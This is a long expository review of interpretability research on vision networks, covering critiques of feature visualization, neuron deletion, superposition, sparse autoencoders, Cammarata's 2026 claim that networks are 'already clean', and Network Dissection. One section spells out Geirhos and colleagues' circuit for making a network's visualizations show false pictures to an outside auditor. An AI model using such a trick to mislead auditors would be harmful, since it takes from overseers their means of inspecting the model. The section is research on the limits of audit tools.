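The squares were also large, with sides 40% of the image's width, so each covered 16% of the image. A square that hides a dog's snout will often hide much of its face, and one that hides a baseball's stitching hides the ball. The task could show whether people knew roughly where the cause was, but it could hardly distinguish a snout detector from a face detector. A better test would remove one candidate cause and leave the other, for example by erasing the stitching from the ball. Zimmermann and colleagues themselves suggested more complex interventions. Later researchers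 have kept the squares and used the task to compare newer visualization methods. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), for example, reports such a comparison with 191 participants.

### A network with false pictures

Both experiments took for granted that the picture and the neuron's behaviour are at least connected. Geirhos and colleagues showed that someone who controls the network can break this connection. They started with two neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, one for donuts with activation $D$ and one for feathers with activation $F$. They then trained a small classifier whose output $E$ is 1 for photographs and 0 for optimized images, and connected everything as follows:

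$$B=\max(0,\;D-kE),\qquad C=\max(0,\;F+kE-k),\qquad A=B+C$$

The constant $k$ is larger than any activation of the two original neurons. With $k=100$, $D=3$ and $F=8$, the circuit works like this:

| Input | E | B | C | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 1 | max(0, 3 − 100) = 0 | max(0, 8 + 100 − 100) = 8 | 8, the feather neuron's value |
| Optimized image | 0 | max(0, 3 − 0) = 3 | max(0, 8 + 0 − 100) = 0 | 3, the donut neuron's value |

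The new neuron $A$ responds to feathers in photographs, but its feature visualization shows a donut. The optimizer starts from random noise and never produces anything resembling a photograph along the way, so it always follows the gradient of the donut neuron. The classifier can distinguish photographs from the optimizer's images with 99.5% accuracy, even when the optimization is only partly finished.

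Geirhos and colleagues repeated the circuit for every neuron in the last layer, so that each neuron's visualization showed another neuron's picture. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They also made the optimizer draw the Mona Lisa by writing the painting into the weights of an additional filter.

Their second method, which needs no classifier, added filters to a ResNet-50 that are inactive on natural images and turn on only at the extreme activations that optimization produces. All 512 neurons in one layer then had nearly identical pictures, while the network's accuracy did not change.

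The researchers present the altered networks as a proof of concept and largely agree that nobody builds networks like this. But the trick would still matter to an outside auditor examining a network whose developer has something to hide. An auditor who knew about it could look for the added classifier in the weights, but the developer could then try a different trick. Using dataset examples instead of optimized images would not solve the problem, because with a lower threshold the silent filters could also change which photographs activate a neuron most. Other researchers have since manipulated top dataset examples by another method.

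### The route through an ordinary network

The altered network processes photographs and optimized images along different paths. Geirhos and colleagues wondered whether something similar happens in an unaltered network. If an optimized image for "cat" explains how InceptionV1 recognizes cats, it should activate roughly the same neurons on the way to the last layer as photographs of cats do.

They made ten optimized images for each of ten random classes. For every layer, they calculated the rank correlation $r$ between the activations for two images, which measures whether the same neurons are relatively active at the same positions. They then put the result on a scale:

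$$s=\frac{r_{\text{optimized, same class}}-r_{\text{photos, different classes}}}{r_{\text{photos, same class}}-r_{\text{photos, different classes}}}$$

The score is 1 if an optimized image resembles photographs of its class as closely as those photographs resemble each other, and 0 if it resembles them no more than a photograph of another class does. The score was close to 0 through the first two-thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. The researchers concluded that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images.

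A reviewer asked whether optimized images fail this check only because they are unusual. Geirhos and colleagues then ran the comparison on photographs from two other datasets, one of which contains no ImageNet classes. In all but the last few layers, photographs of the same class in these datasets still resembled each other far more than optimized images resembled ImageNet photographs. An ordinary change of dataset therefore can't explain the result, but optimized images may be stranger than anything in either dataset.

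The measurement still doesn't fully support the conclusion. The correlation counts every activation in a layer equally, including those for sky, grass and furniture that have little to do with the class. An optimized image that leaves out the background, as intended, will differ from photographs in many activations. Comparing only the activations that contribute most to the class score would show whether the network uses the same features to classify both kinds of image.

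The check also covered only class neurons in the last layer, which an image reaches after passing through the most layers, and not the curve detectors in mixed3b, the optimists' best-documented case. Passing the check would also prove little. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a neuron that detects grass but whose optimized image shows a realistic cow on grass. That image would pass and still mislead people about what the neuron detects. Dataset examples pass automatically because they are photographs.

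### What the highest point reveals about a function

At best, activation maximization finds the input that activates a neuron most. Geirhos and colleagues proved that this guarantees almost nothing about how the neuron responds to other inputs. The theorem holds even when an observer has the exact images with the highest and lowest activation, knows both activation values, and can use any rule to make predictions from them.

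One simple rule is to predict the midpoint between the two values for every image, which is never wrong by more than half the range. The theorem states that no rule can guarantee anything better. For every neural network $f$ and every rule, there is another network $f'$ with the same two images and values, for which the rule's prediction $g$ satisfies

$$\sup_x |f'(x)-g(x)|\;\ge\;\frac{f'_{\max}-f'_{\min}}{2}$$

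The left side is the largest error over all possible images.

A single-pixel image illustrates the idea of the proof. Suppose the observer knows only that a neuron has its lowest activation, 0, at brightness 0.2 and its highest, 1, at brightness 0.8. One such neuron stays at 0 until brightness 0.5 and then climbs to 1. Another starts climbing at 0.2 and reaches 1 by 0.5. At brightness 0.5, the first outputs 0 and the second outputs 1. The observer can't tell the two neurons apart, so any prediction must be wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. A second theorem shows that the observer can't be guaranteed even to tell whether an activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

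These functions are simple, so nobody can dismiss them as mathematical oddities. But the theorem concerns the worst error over all possible images, most of which look like noise. It does not estimate how often people will be wrong about photographs, so the participants' score of 82% does not contradict it. Geirhos and colleagues reply that the same participants would do badly on other functions with the same pictures, and that they have no way of knowing which kind of function they are dealing with. The researchers leave open whether training on real photographs tends to produce functions on which people do well. The argument also applies to dataset examples, so it can't explain why those worked better in the experiments.

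The theorem does suggest that pictures should be more informative when a neuron is known to be simple. A linear neuron, for example, only computes a weighted sum of the pixels. When pixels can only range from black to white, the image that activates it most shows whether each weight is positive or negative but not how large it is. Geirhos and colleagues note that a penalty on the image could make such pictures reliable.

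They also measured how sharply the gradient turned at the start of optimization for 84 InceptionV1 neurons and compared this angle with the neurons' forced-choice scores. The gradient of a linear neuron would not turn. Neurons with smaller angles tended to be easier to interpret, with a rank correlation of −0.36 between angle and score. A second measure of linearity showed no relationship with the scores, and the researchers call the evidence preliminary.

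### Pictures alongside other evidence

Supporters of feature visualization can fairly say that they never meant the pictures to be used alone. *Feature Visualization* said in 2017 that the method would never give a completely satisfactory understanding without other tools. In the 2021 study, participants did no better with the simplest combination, optimized images together with dataset examples, than with either kind alone. But the account of the curve detectors also relied on weights, rotated photographs and artificial curves, and neither experiment gave participants anything comparable.

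Geirhos and colleagues recommend using the pictures to explore a network but not to confirm conclusions about it. This fits the more successful cases, such as the whale and baseball experiment, where the activation atlas supplied only the guess.

The critics' experiments also tested only the 2017 method, and newer methods may do better. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) stopped maximizing activation. They instead search for an image whose activations in earlier layers are distributed like those of real photographs, and they report that this produced more understandable pictures in a study with human participants. For neurons inside the network, they use the image patches that activate the neuron most. This can reintroduce things that only happen to appear with the feature, such as the grass behind a bird's beak, so they weight each activation by its relevance to the neuron. Relying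 on real images gives up some of the independence from dataset examples that was the original argument for optimization.

Dataset examples can mislead. The examples that most strongly activated CLIP's East Africa neuron gave a wrong idea of what it usually responds to. The forced-choice test, as Borowski and colleagues ran it, would not expose such a mistake, because its strongly activating photographs come from the same extreme of a neuron's activation range as the examples.

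An experiment could address this by using photographs that separate features that usually appear together, such as a striped shirt and a plain white ball for the baseball neuron. If people who had also seen optimized images predicted the neuron's responses better than people who had seen only dataset examples, the result would provide the missing support for the claim about causes. A third group could receive the neuron's main incoming weights as well as the pictures, to test whether the pictures work best as part of a larger explanation.

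## Whether single neurons were the right thing to study

The forced-choice test measures how well pictures describe one neuron. But even a perfect description of a neuron would be of limited use if the network stores its knowledge in combinations of neurons. Some researchers suspected this from the beginning, and by 2023 much of the field had stopped trying to interpret single neurons. In October 2026, Cammarata, who had helped supply the main evidence for that shift, said the evidence was mistaken.

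### Random mixtures of neurons

In 2013, the year Zeiler and Fergus published their pictures, *Intriguing properties of neural networks* by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues questioned the practice of naming neurons. The usual way to find out what neuron $i$ detects was to collect the images that activate it most. If $\phi(x)$ is a layer's activation vector for image $x$, this means ranking images by $\phi(x)\cdot e_i$, where $e_i$ has a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere. The paper also ranked images by $\phi(x)\cdot v$, where $v$ is a list of random numbers, so the ranking depended on a random mixture of all the layer's neurons.

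"Intriguing properties of neural networks" (Szegedy et al., 2013) compared the images that most activate a single neuron with those that most activate a random mixture of neurons in the same layer. In both AlexNet and a network for handwritten digits, the top images for a random mixture seemed to have as much in common as those for a single neuron. The paper concluded that the meaning lies in the layer's activations as a whole and that individual neurons have no special status.

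Random mixtures of neurons may seem meaningful simply because similar photographs produce similar activation vectors. These vectors form clusters, so the photographs farthest out in any direction will probably resemble one another, and a person will see a theme in them whether or not the network uses that direction. This weakens the case for random mixtures, but it equally weakens the case for naming neurons by their top images alone. The comparison also relied on human impressions. In a similar but quantitative comparison using Network Dissection, a program that matches neurons with labelled concepts, single neurons did better than random mixtures.

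### Deleting neurons

Neuroscientists often study what a part of the brain does by observing what happens when it is damaged. In *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, Morcos and Barrett (2018) described how they and their team did the same with image classifiers, deleting neurons one at a time and in groups and measuring how much the network's performance fell. They wanted to know whether neurons that respond only to images of one category, such as "cat neurons", matter more than neurons that respond to a seemingly random assortment of images.

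"On the importance of single directions for generalization" (Morcos et al., 2018) found little relationship between how selectively a neuron responded to one class of image and how much deleting it hurt the network's performance. Deleting a neuron that responded mainly to cats did no more harm, on average, than deleting one whose responses were hard to interpret. Networks that classified new images well also withstood deletions better than those that had merely memorized their training images. This suggests that networks that generalize well depend less on any one neuron.

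Deleting a neuron may not show whether the feature it detects matters. If two neurons both detect cats and the network needs only one, deleting either will change almost nothing, even if cat detection is essential. *Selectivity Considered Harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2021) describes several follow-up studies. One confirmed the result for single deletions, but selectivity appeared beneficial when its researchers deleted neurons cumulatively. Another found that deleting a selective neuron did lower accuracy for particular classes, though not always for the neuron's preferred class. Accuracy on other classes improved, which hid the damage in the overall accuracy. *What One Neuron Knows* reports that in networks that generate images, removing units associated with particular objects made those objects rarer in the output.

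### Training a network to have fewer cat neurons

A deletion experiment also starts too late to answer one important question. The network has already learned to work with the neuron in place, so its removal can't reveal whether the network needed such a neuron to begin with. Leavitt and Morcos therefore changed the training. They gave each neuron a selectivity index,

$$SI=\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

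where $\mu_{\max}$ is the neuron's average activation for the class it responds to most and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average for all other classes. (A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) A neuron that responds equally to every class scores 0, and one that responds to a single class scores 1. They then added the average index over the network to the quantity that training minimizes:

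$$\text{loss}=-\sum_c y_c\log \hat{y}_c-\alpha\,\mu_{SI}$$

The first term is the ordinary penalty for wrong classifications. Training also discourages selective neurons when $\alpha$ is negative and encourages them when $\alpha$ is positive. For each setting, the researchers trained 20 copies of a network from different random starts.

| Network and dataset | Change in selectivity | Effect on test accuracy |
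|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | reduced | up by more than 2% |
| ResNet50, Tiny ImageNet | reduced | up by 1% |
| ResNet20, CIFAR10 | reduced to about two-fifths | none |
| ResNet20, CIFAR10 | reduced to about one-twentieth | down by about 2% |
| All networks tested | increased | clearly down |

Leavitt and Morcos checked whether the networks had moved their selectivity from individual neurons into combinations of neurons. They searched each layer for the most selective set of directions they could find. Those directions had also lost selectivity, so the networks had learned to classify images without it.

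These experiments are careful, but they concern a narrower kind of neuron than those in the OpenAI catalogue. A neuron with an average activation of 3 for cats and 1 for everything else has an index of 0.5. A curve detector might average 1.2 for clocks, its best class, and 1.0 for the rest, which gives 0.09. By this measure, the curve detectors, the best-understood neurons in InceptionV1, would count as confusing. The confusing neurons in the deletion experiments may also have detected something that burgers and giraffes share, such as a colour or a texture. Some evidence for this comes from a study that Leavitt and Morcos review, in which neurons tuned to edges at a particular angle were more common in networks that handled new images well. Deleting those neurons did more damage than deleting less sharply tuned ones.

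The early experiments are good evidence against trying to explain a network through a few neurons that respond mainly to one class, such as cats. But they don't show that single neurons are meaningless, because a neuron can detect a meaningful feature that many classes share.

### The cat-and-car neuron

Polysemantic neurons are a more serious problem for anyone who wants to read a network neuron by neuron. Olah and colleagues gave the standard example in *Zoom In*, neuron 55 in InceptionV1's mixed4e module (4e:55), which responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. They considered whether these share some subtle visual property but rejected the idea because the optimized images showed a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and the shiny front of a car.

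Such neurons make the circuits that depend on them harder to interpret. If a later neuron has a large positive weight from 4e:55, you can't tell from the weight whether the later neuron detects cats or cars. If many neurons are like this, each connection in a circuit has several possible meanings, and the number of combinations grows quickly.

*Zoom In* also suggested how polysemantic neurons might arise. In mixed4c, Olah and colleagues found a car-detecting neuron with positive weights for windows in the upper part of its field of view and for wheels in the lower part. They expected the next layer to refine this car detector, but its output seemed to spread over several neurons that mainly detected dogs. The network had apparently learned a clean car feature and then mixed it with other features.

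They called this superposition and explained it as a way for the network to save neurons. Cars and dogs rarely appear at the same place in an image, so a later layer can still tell which is present from the pattern of activity across the dog neurons. The network can then use the freed neuron for another feature.

### Three features in two neurons

A small example shows how this could work. Suppose a layer has two neurons and must represent three features: a floppy-eared dog, a pointy-eared dog and a car. The first dog activates only neuron 1, the second activates only neuron 2, and the car activates both. Three neurons in the next layer recover the features from the activations $n_1$ and $n_2$ by computing

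$$\max(0,\,n_1-n_2),\qquad \max(0,\,n_2-n_1),\qquad \max(0,\,n_1+n_2-1)$$

| Image contains | $n_1$ | $n_2$ | Floppy-eared dog | Pointy-eared dog | Car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floppy-eared dog | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Pointy-eared dog | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Car | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Both dogs | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The first three rows come out correctly, although both neurons are polysemantic and the layer has no car neuron. Feature visualization of neuron 1 might show a dog, a car or some mixture. In the last row, both dogs occur together and the network wrongly detects a car, so the scheme is useful only if that combination is rare.

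A layer of $d$ neurons has only $d$ directions at right angles to each other, but when $d$ is large, it has an enormous number that are nearly at right angles. Two random directions in mixed4e, which has 832 neurons, typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt{832}\approx 0.035$. If ten other features are active, they disturb the reading of a feature by about $\sqrt{10}\times 0.035\approx 0.11$ of its full strength, which a network could probably tolerate. With hundreds active, the interference would be too large for the network to read the feature reliably.

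Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic trained tiny networks on artificial data to study this trade-off in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). When features often occurred together, the networks represented the most important ones and dropped the others. As the features became rarer, the networks began to represent more of them than they had neurons. This showed that superposition can happen, but the evidence for it in InceptionV1 was mainly the car circuit.

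The example also shows that this evidence needs to include a neuron that combines the two responses, such as a third neuron that computes $n_1+n_2-1$. The first two neurons respond to cars whether or not the third exists. Without such a neuron, the network has not stored the car anywhere and has lost the distinction between a car and two dogs.

### Unmixing with sparse autoencoders

If a layer does hold more features than neurons, researchers need a way to find the directions that correspond to them. In a sparse autoencoder, these directions are the entries of the learned dictionary. For an activation vector $x$, the autoencoder computes

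$$f=\max(0,\;W_e x+b_e),\qquad \hat{x}=W_d f+b_d$$

Here $f$ says how much of each dictionary entry to use, the columns of $W_d$ are the entries themselves, all of length 1, and $b_e$ and $b_d$ are learned constants. Training minimizes

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i$$

The first part of the training objective rewards an accurate reconstruction, and the second penalizes heavy use of the dictionary. Researchers then examine each entry as they used to examine neurons, by looking at the images that activate it.

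In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) applied the method to the network's early layers, where the OpenAI group had done its most thorough work. The resulting dictionary contained additional curve detectors and split some polysemantic neurons into parts that were easier to understand. Finding gaps in the most carefully studied family of neurons in any vision network is impressive. But the known curve neurons had been readable without the new method, so the result suggests that reading single neurons had been incomplete in these layers, but hardly a mistake.

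Researchers turned to CLIP in 2025. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach and colleagues scored CLIP's neurons and dictionary entries by how similar the images that activate each one are to one another. The dictionary entries scored higher. Changing a single entry in CLIP's image encoder could also steer what a connected language model wrote about an image. In *Steering CLIP's Vision Transformer with Sparse Autoencoders*, Joseph and colleagues found less difference between the two. About 10 to 15% of CLIP's neurons, and about the same share of dictionary entries, had a precise enough effect on the output to be useful for steering. But because the dictionary was larger, it gave the researchers thousands more useful entries, some of which they used to defend CLIP against typographic attacks.

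A dictionary can also contain entries that don't correspond to anything the network uses. In the example above, the vector (1, 1) could be the sum of two entries, (1, 0) and (0, 1), each used once, at a total penalty of 2. A single entry of length 1 that points halfway between them could produce the same vector if used 1.41 times, at a penalty of 1.41. So if two neurons often fire together, training favors creating an entry for the pair, whether the rest of the network treats the pair as a car or as two dogs.

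### Cammarata's reversal

Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* disputes the original evidence for superposition in vision networks, including both examples from *Zoom In*. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis. Some details of the tests come from press accounts.

The first example is the cat-and-car neuron, 4e:55. In *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, an article from the Chinese technology outlet Leiphone, 高 (2026) reports that Cammarata now believes the neuron detects a V shape rather than cats or cars. Pointed fox faces, flames, the front of a car and the spreading water jets of a fireboat all activate it. Round things, like balls, wheels and round faces, push its activation in the negative direction.

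In this account, the old feature visualizations were partly to blame. ImageNet contains many cats and dogs, and optimizing an image for the highest possible activation tends to add whiskers and fur to whatever the neuron really detects. Cammarata's team adjusted the method so that the synthetic image had to produce activations in earlier layers like those produced by real photographs. They also studied both what raises and what lowers the neuron's activation.

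If this is right, it is one of the clearest cases of feature visualization misleading its own developers. *Zoom In* considered a shared visual property but rejected it because of the optimized images. It took the whiskers in those images as evidence that the neuron detected cats, much the kind of mistake Geirhos and colleagues warned about with their example of a grass detector whose picture contains a cow. The evidence from round shapes is weaker because rectification hides negative values from later layers, as it does with the Trump neuron.

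The second example is the circuit that seemed to store a car feature among dog neurons. Cammarata reports finding it with Olah in 2019 and knows of no other like it, published or not. They had assumed that later neurons separated the car signal from the dog signals, but Cammarata checked and found none that did. With help from AI agents, the team traced gradients and cut connections, and concluded that the supposed dog neurons detect whether an object faces the camera and is symmetrical. Their signal then helps the model recognize both cars and dogs.

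These two findings are compatible. Later layers do use the neurons to recognize cars, but a neuron that detects something facing the camera can help with that even if its layer contains no hidden car feature. Superposition requires the pattern across the neurons to represent something that the individual neurons do not. In the toy example, the crucial part is the third reader, $\max(0,\,n_1+n_2-1)$, which Cammarata reports is missing from InceptionV1.

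### A modernized InceptionV1

Cammarata says InceptionV1's late layers were so hard to read because the architecture made them overflow, and that weak interpretability tools made the confusion look worse. Removing two examples would not explain the difficulty. Cammarata finds 99 to 100% of the last-layer neurons easy to interpret in the version that includes changes researchers have since developed to help deep layers learn.

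Cammarata changed both the tools and the architecture, and both changes probably helped. Cammarata notes that networks retrained with the original architecture still have messy deep layers, which suggests that the architecture made a difference beyond the better pictures. 高 adds that the new tools also made many more neurons of the original InceptionV1 readable.

Still, the figure of 99 to 100% has the same weakness as OpenAI's 38 out of 50 for CLIP, because each rests on the judgement of someone who knows the network intimately and has a theory about it. It also comes from the layer where one would most expect such a result. The last layer of the original InceptionV1 has slightly more neurons than there are classes, so there is room for one neuron per class and little need for superposition.

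The smaller versions are therefore more informative. Cammarata found the network broadly readable across the 300-fold range of sizes. One neuron in a small network might respond to cars in general, while a larger network divides that role among neurons for many specific kinds of car. If size means the number of parameters, a 300-fold range corresponds to roughly a 17-fold range in width, because the number of weights between two layers grows with the product of their widths. The narrowest networks would then have had far fewer last-layer neurons than classes, but according to Cammarata, their neurons responded to broader categories rather than to mixtures of unrelated things.

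### Recursive generalization

Even in Cammarata's account, many neurons respond to several things. The essay attributes most of these cases to what it calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron starts responding to something related to what it already detects, and later to something related to that. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and ended up responding to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". In a visual example, a neuron that starts with yellow rapeseed flowers might spread to other yellow things, to round things and to dogs in fields of flowers, and eventually to broccoli. Someone who saw only the flowers and the broccoli would call it polysemantic.

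Cammarata traces the idea to a little-noticed passage in the 2021 work on CLIP. The idea fits CLIP well, since the Trump neuron's weaker responses to Mike Pence and the mental illness neuron's responses to drugs and sad faces look like branches of this kind.

Which of the two explanations is right affects how researchers can study a neuron. If a network packs features together arbitrarily, knowing one thing a neuron responds to gives no clue to the others, and researchers have to separate its features before they can study it. If the responses are related, they can start with the strongest one and trace how the others connect to it.

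Almost any two concepts, even cats and cars, can be linked in enough steps, so recursive generalization is hard to refute when someone proposes it after seeing what a finished neuron responds to. Observing the neuron throughout training gives much better evidence, because the intermediate steps have to appear in the right order. Cammarata says that when this was done with the least readable neurons in retrained copies of the original InceptionV1, they turned out to be expanding to reasonable, related concepts. A useful control would be to give people a mix of concept pairs, some drawn at random and some from real neurons, and ask them to construct a path between the concepts in each pair. If they succeeded about equally often with both kinds, the paths would not explain why a neuron responds to both of its concepts.

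### From 480 neurons to ten

Supporters of superposition could object that a network with enough neurons has no need for it. To answer this objection, Cammarata reduced mixed3b, the module that contains the ten curve detectors, from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. InceptionV1 has no shortcut connections, so all information had to pass through those 10 neurons. If a shortage of neurons causes superposition, a 48-fold reduction should produce it.

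All ten neurons were interpretable. One responded to curves and rings and had replaced the ten curve detectors for different orientations, and two together had replaced many detectors for round shapes. The neurons responded to a wider range of things than before, but the things each one responded to were still related.

This result is striking, but mixed3b may be the wrong layer to test. In Elhage and colleagues' experiments, networks with too few neurons used superposition only if features were rare. Otherwise they represented only the most important features. Curves and edges occur in nearly every photograph, and even curve neuron 379, which is tuned to a single orientation, fires in 11% of cases. With features this common, the theory of superposition would also predict that a network with ten neurons learns ten broad features. The same reduction in a late layer, where features include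 fireboats and noodles, would be a harder test of Cammarata's view.

It also matters whether the squeezed network could still distinguish the orientations of curves. If it couldn't, it had simply learned less, but if it could, the information must have been in the relative activations of several neurons, no matter how readable each one was.

Cammarata also used the argument against sparse autoencoders. According to 高, their dictionary entries responded to a several times broader range of things than the original neurons did. That would count against a method meant to find narrower features. But the result depends on the size of the dictionary and the strength of the penalty, and it doesn't undermine Gorton's additional curve detectors, which anyone can check by drawing curves at the missing orientations.

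### The replies

The essay drew enthusiastic reactions, and one researcher called it a major moment in the history of science. Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, also gives the views of three sceptics.

Chris Potts of Stanford University said that the essay is little more than a hunch and doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Cammarata roughly concedes the first point by calling it a working hypothesis. But "hunch" seems harsh for the car circuit finding, which is a specific claim about the weights of a public network that others can check.

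Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, which works on AI safety theory, objected that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the most advanced models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Hilton and Cammarata could both be right, because someone can know what every neuron in a layer responds to and still not know how the network arrives at its answers.

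Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the work interesting but saw no significant change to the overall state of interpretability. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026) reports a more pointed criticism, that the claim stretches the word "readable" too far. This is the weakest point of the argument, because if a neuron counts as readable whenever its responses can be linked somehow, almost any network will have a high share of readable neurons. Cammarata accepts that such percentages depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as a single thing, and considers why things share a neuron more important than the score.

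According to Newsroom America, Cammarata has also said that some readers took the claims too far, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question. The evidence from language models doesn't settle this either. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that removing the weakest 92.2% of one model's neuron activations raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. But in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) found that larger models need more neurons for each piece of text.

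### What would decide between the two accounts

Experiments can test the disagreement between the two sides. If superposition is at work, some later part of the network must respond to a combination of neurons in a way that their separate meanings do not explain. In the toy example, raising either neuron alone leaves the car reader at zero, while raising both turns it on. Researchers could run the same test on the dog neurons in InceptionV1. If these neurons represent only that an object faces the camera, raising them in the proportions that a car produces should support "car" no more than raising them equally strongly in other proportions. If the car proportions do support "car" more, a later part of the network is reading the hidden car. Testing many late-layer features this way would provide stronger evidence than the single circuit on which both the original claim and its retraction rest.

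The V shape is even easier to test, because the work on curve detectors provides a template. Researchers could draw V shapes at many angles and sizes, in different colours, and check whether 4e:55 responds to them as strongly as it does to cats and cars. If it detects V shapes, it should also respond little to flat-fronted vans and to cats photographed so that their faces form no V. If it responds more strongly to a flat-fronted van than to a drawn V, the old description was better. People who took no part in the research could judge the modernized InceptionV1 in the forced-choice test, using photographs that activate its neurons moderately as well as very strongly. This would measure what others can predict, rather than rely on one expert's opinion of what is readable.

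Both accounts might also be correct about different parts of a network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in a transformer's residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its results, but not in the neurons that do the computing. One reason is that superposition everywhere would create too much interference. A similar division may apply to CLIP. The 2,560 "neurons" that OpenAI studied in RN50x4 are the rectified outputs of a block with a shortcut connection, so they contain a running total from several blocks. InceptionV1 has no shortcuts, so it has no such total. Superposition could therefore be more likely in these CLIP neurons than in InceptionV1, the network on which Cammarata's argument mainly rests.

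CLIP's missing San Francisco neuron would make a good test case. If Cammarata is right, the neurons that together let CLIP recognize the city respond to related things, such as steep streets, fog or suspension bridges. Under superposition, many of them would be unrelated to the city, and a later layer or the caption matching would depend on their exact mixture. OpenAI's researchers looked for a few simple parts and didn't find them, but they could easily have missed a combination of weak contributions from several dozen related neurons.

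## Whether larger vision models are easier or harder to read

If superposition makes neurons hard to read, larger networks should be easier to read, because more neurons reduce the need to mix features. Zimmermann and colleagues gave this as one reason for optimism when they compared vision models in 2023. They also noted that models trained on more data make decisions more like people's, perhaps because they rely on features that people would use too. But one can just as easily argue that larger models should be harder to read. Training rewards accuracy rather than clarity, so a stronger model may learn useful features that nobody has a word for.

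### The valley of confused abstractions

Chris Olah predicted that models might become harder to interpret, then easier, then harder again as they get stronger. *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (2019), by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, describes a graph Olah used to show this. Very simple models, such as linear regression, are easy to understand because anyone can read their few coefficients. Somewhat stronger models are much harder to understand. Olah's theory was that they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need, so they use confused ones that only partly fit. With more capacity the concepts become crisper, and Olah's example was that InceptionV1 is more interpretable than AlexNet. He expected this improvement to last until models reached roughly human-level performance, after which their concepts would stay crisp but become alien to people.

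The dip in the curve is known as the "Valley of Confused Abstractions", and the forum post *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?* asks whether language models have one too. Olah drew the graph for a talk in about 2017 and has since warned people not to take it too seriously. He based it on informal observations. A network that classifies handwritten digits is easy to understand if it has no hidden layer and very hard to understand if it has one. Larger convolutional networks for small images are perhaps slightly easier, and AlexNet and InceptionV1 are easier still.

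But the training images also change along this series, from digits to ImageNet photographs. Olah has suggested that models trained on easy datasets may be confusing because they overfit, memorizing peculiarities of their training images. If so, AlexNet's clearer neurons could be due mostly to its harder dataset rather than its greater capacity.

### Matching neurons with labelled concepts

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced such impressions with a count. They assembled the Broden dataset, which labels 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts of objects, scenes, materials, textures and colours. For most concepts, the labels mark the exact pixels where the concept appears.

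Their program runs every Broden image through a network and records each neuron's activation at every position. For neuron $k$, it finds the threshold that only the highest 0.5% of these activations exceed. It then enlarges the neuron's grid of activations to the size of the image and marks the region $M_k(x)$ where the activation is above the threshold. Finally, it compares this region with the region $L_c(x)$ that people labelled with concept $c$:

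$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c}=\frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}$$

The score is the shared area divided by the total area the two regions cover. A neuron counts as a detector for a concept if the score exceeds 0.04. If several concepts qualify, the program keeps the one with the highest score.

This threshold is lenient. If a neuron's regions and a concept's regions each cover 100 pixels, 8 shared pixels are enough, because 8/192 is just over 0.04. A "dog detector" could therefore have more than 90% of its marked area outside the dogs. Bau and colleagues found that stricter or looser thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

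They also had people check the labels for a version of AlexNet trained to recognize places. Raters considered 194 of the 256 neurons in its last convolutional layer interpretable. They accepted the program's label for 71% of these, compared with 91% for labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted only 37% of the program's labels. Broden has no category for lines or curves, so the program labelled one neuron "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines". The program would have similar trouble labelling InceptionV1's curve detectors.

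### More concepts in larger networks

To compare networks, Bau and colleagues counted how many different concepts had at least one detector in each network's last convolutional layer. ResNet-152 had the most, followed by VGG-16, GoogLeNet (InceptionV1) and AlexNet. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer version of the study, added DenseNet-161, which came second. The researchers concluded that deeper networks seem to be more interpretable. GoogLeNet's lead over AlexNet agrees with Olah's impression of the two.

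However, ResNet-152 has eight times as many neurons in this layer as AlexNet, so it has many more chances to match a concept. When Zhou and colleagues divided the number of concepts by the number of neurons, VGG-16 came first. Suppose a layer of 256 neurons covers 100 concepts and a layer of 2,048 neurons covers 300. The larger layer covers three times as many concepts, but only 15 per hundred neurons, compared with 39 in the smaller layer. This ratio still doesn't measure the share of readable neurons, because five neurons that detect dogs count as one concept.

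One experiment came closer to isolating width. Bau and colleagues removed AlexNet's fully connected layers, widened its last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 neurons and trained it on photographs of places. The widened network was about as accurate as the standard version and had many more concept detectors. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 and then 2,048 neurons, added few new concepts. AlexNet may have been unable to separate more concepts, or the task may not have required more.

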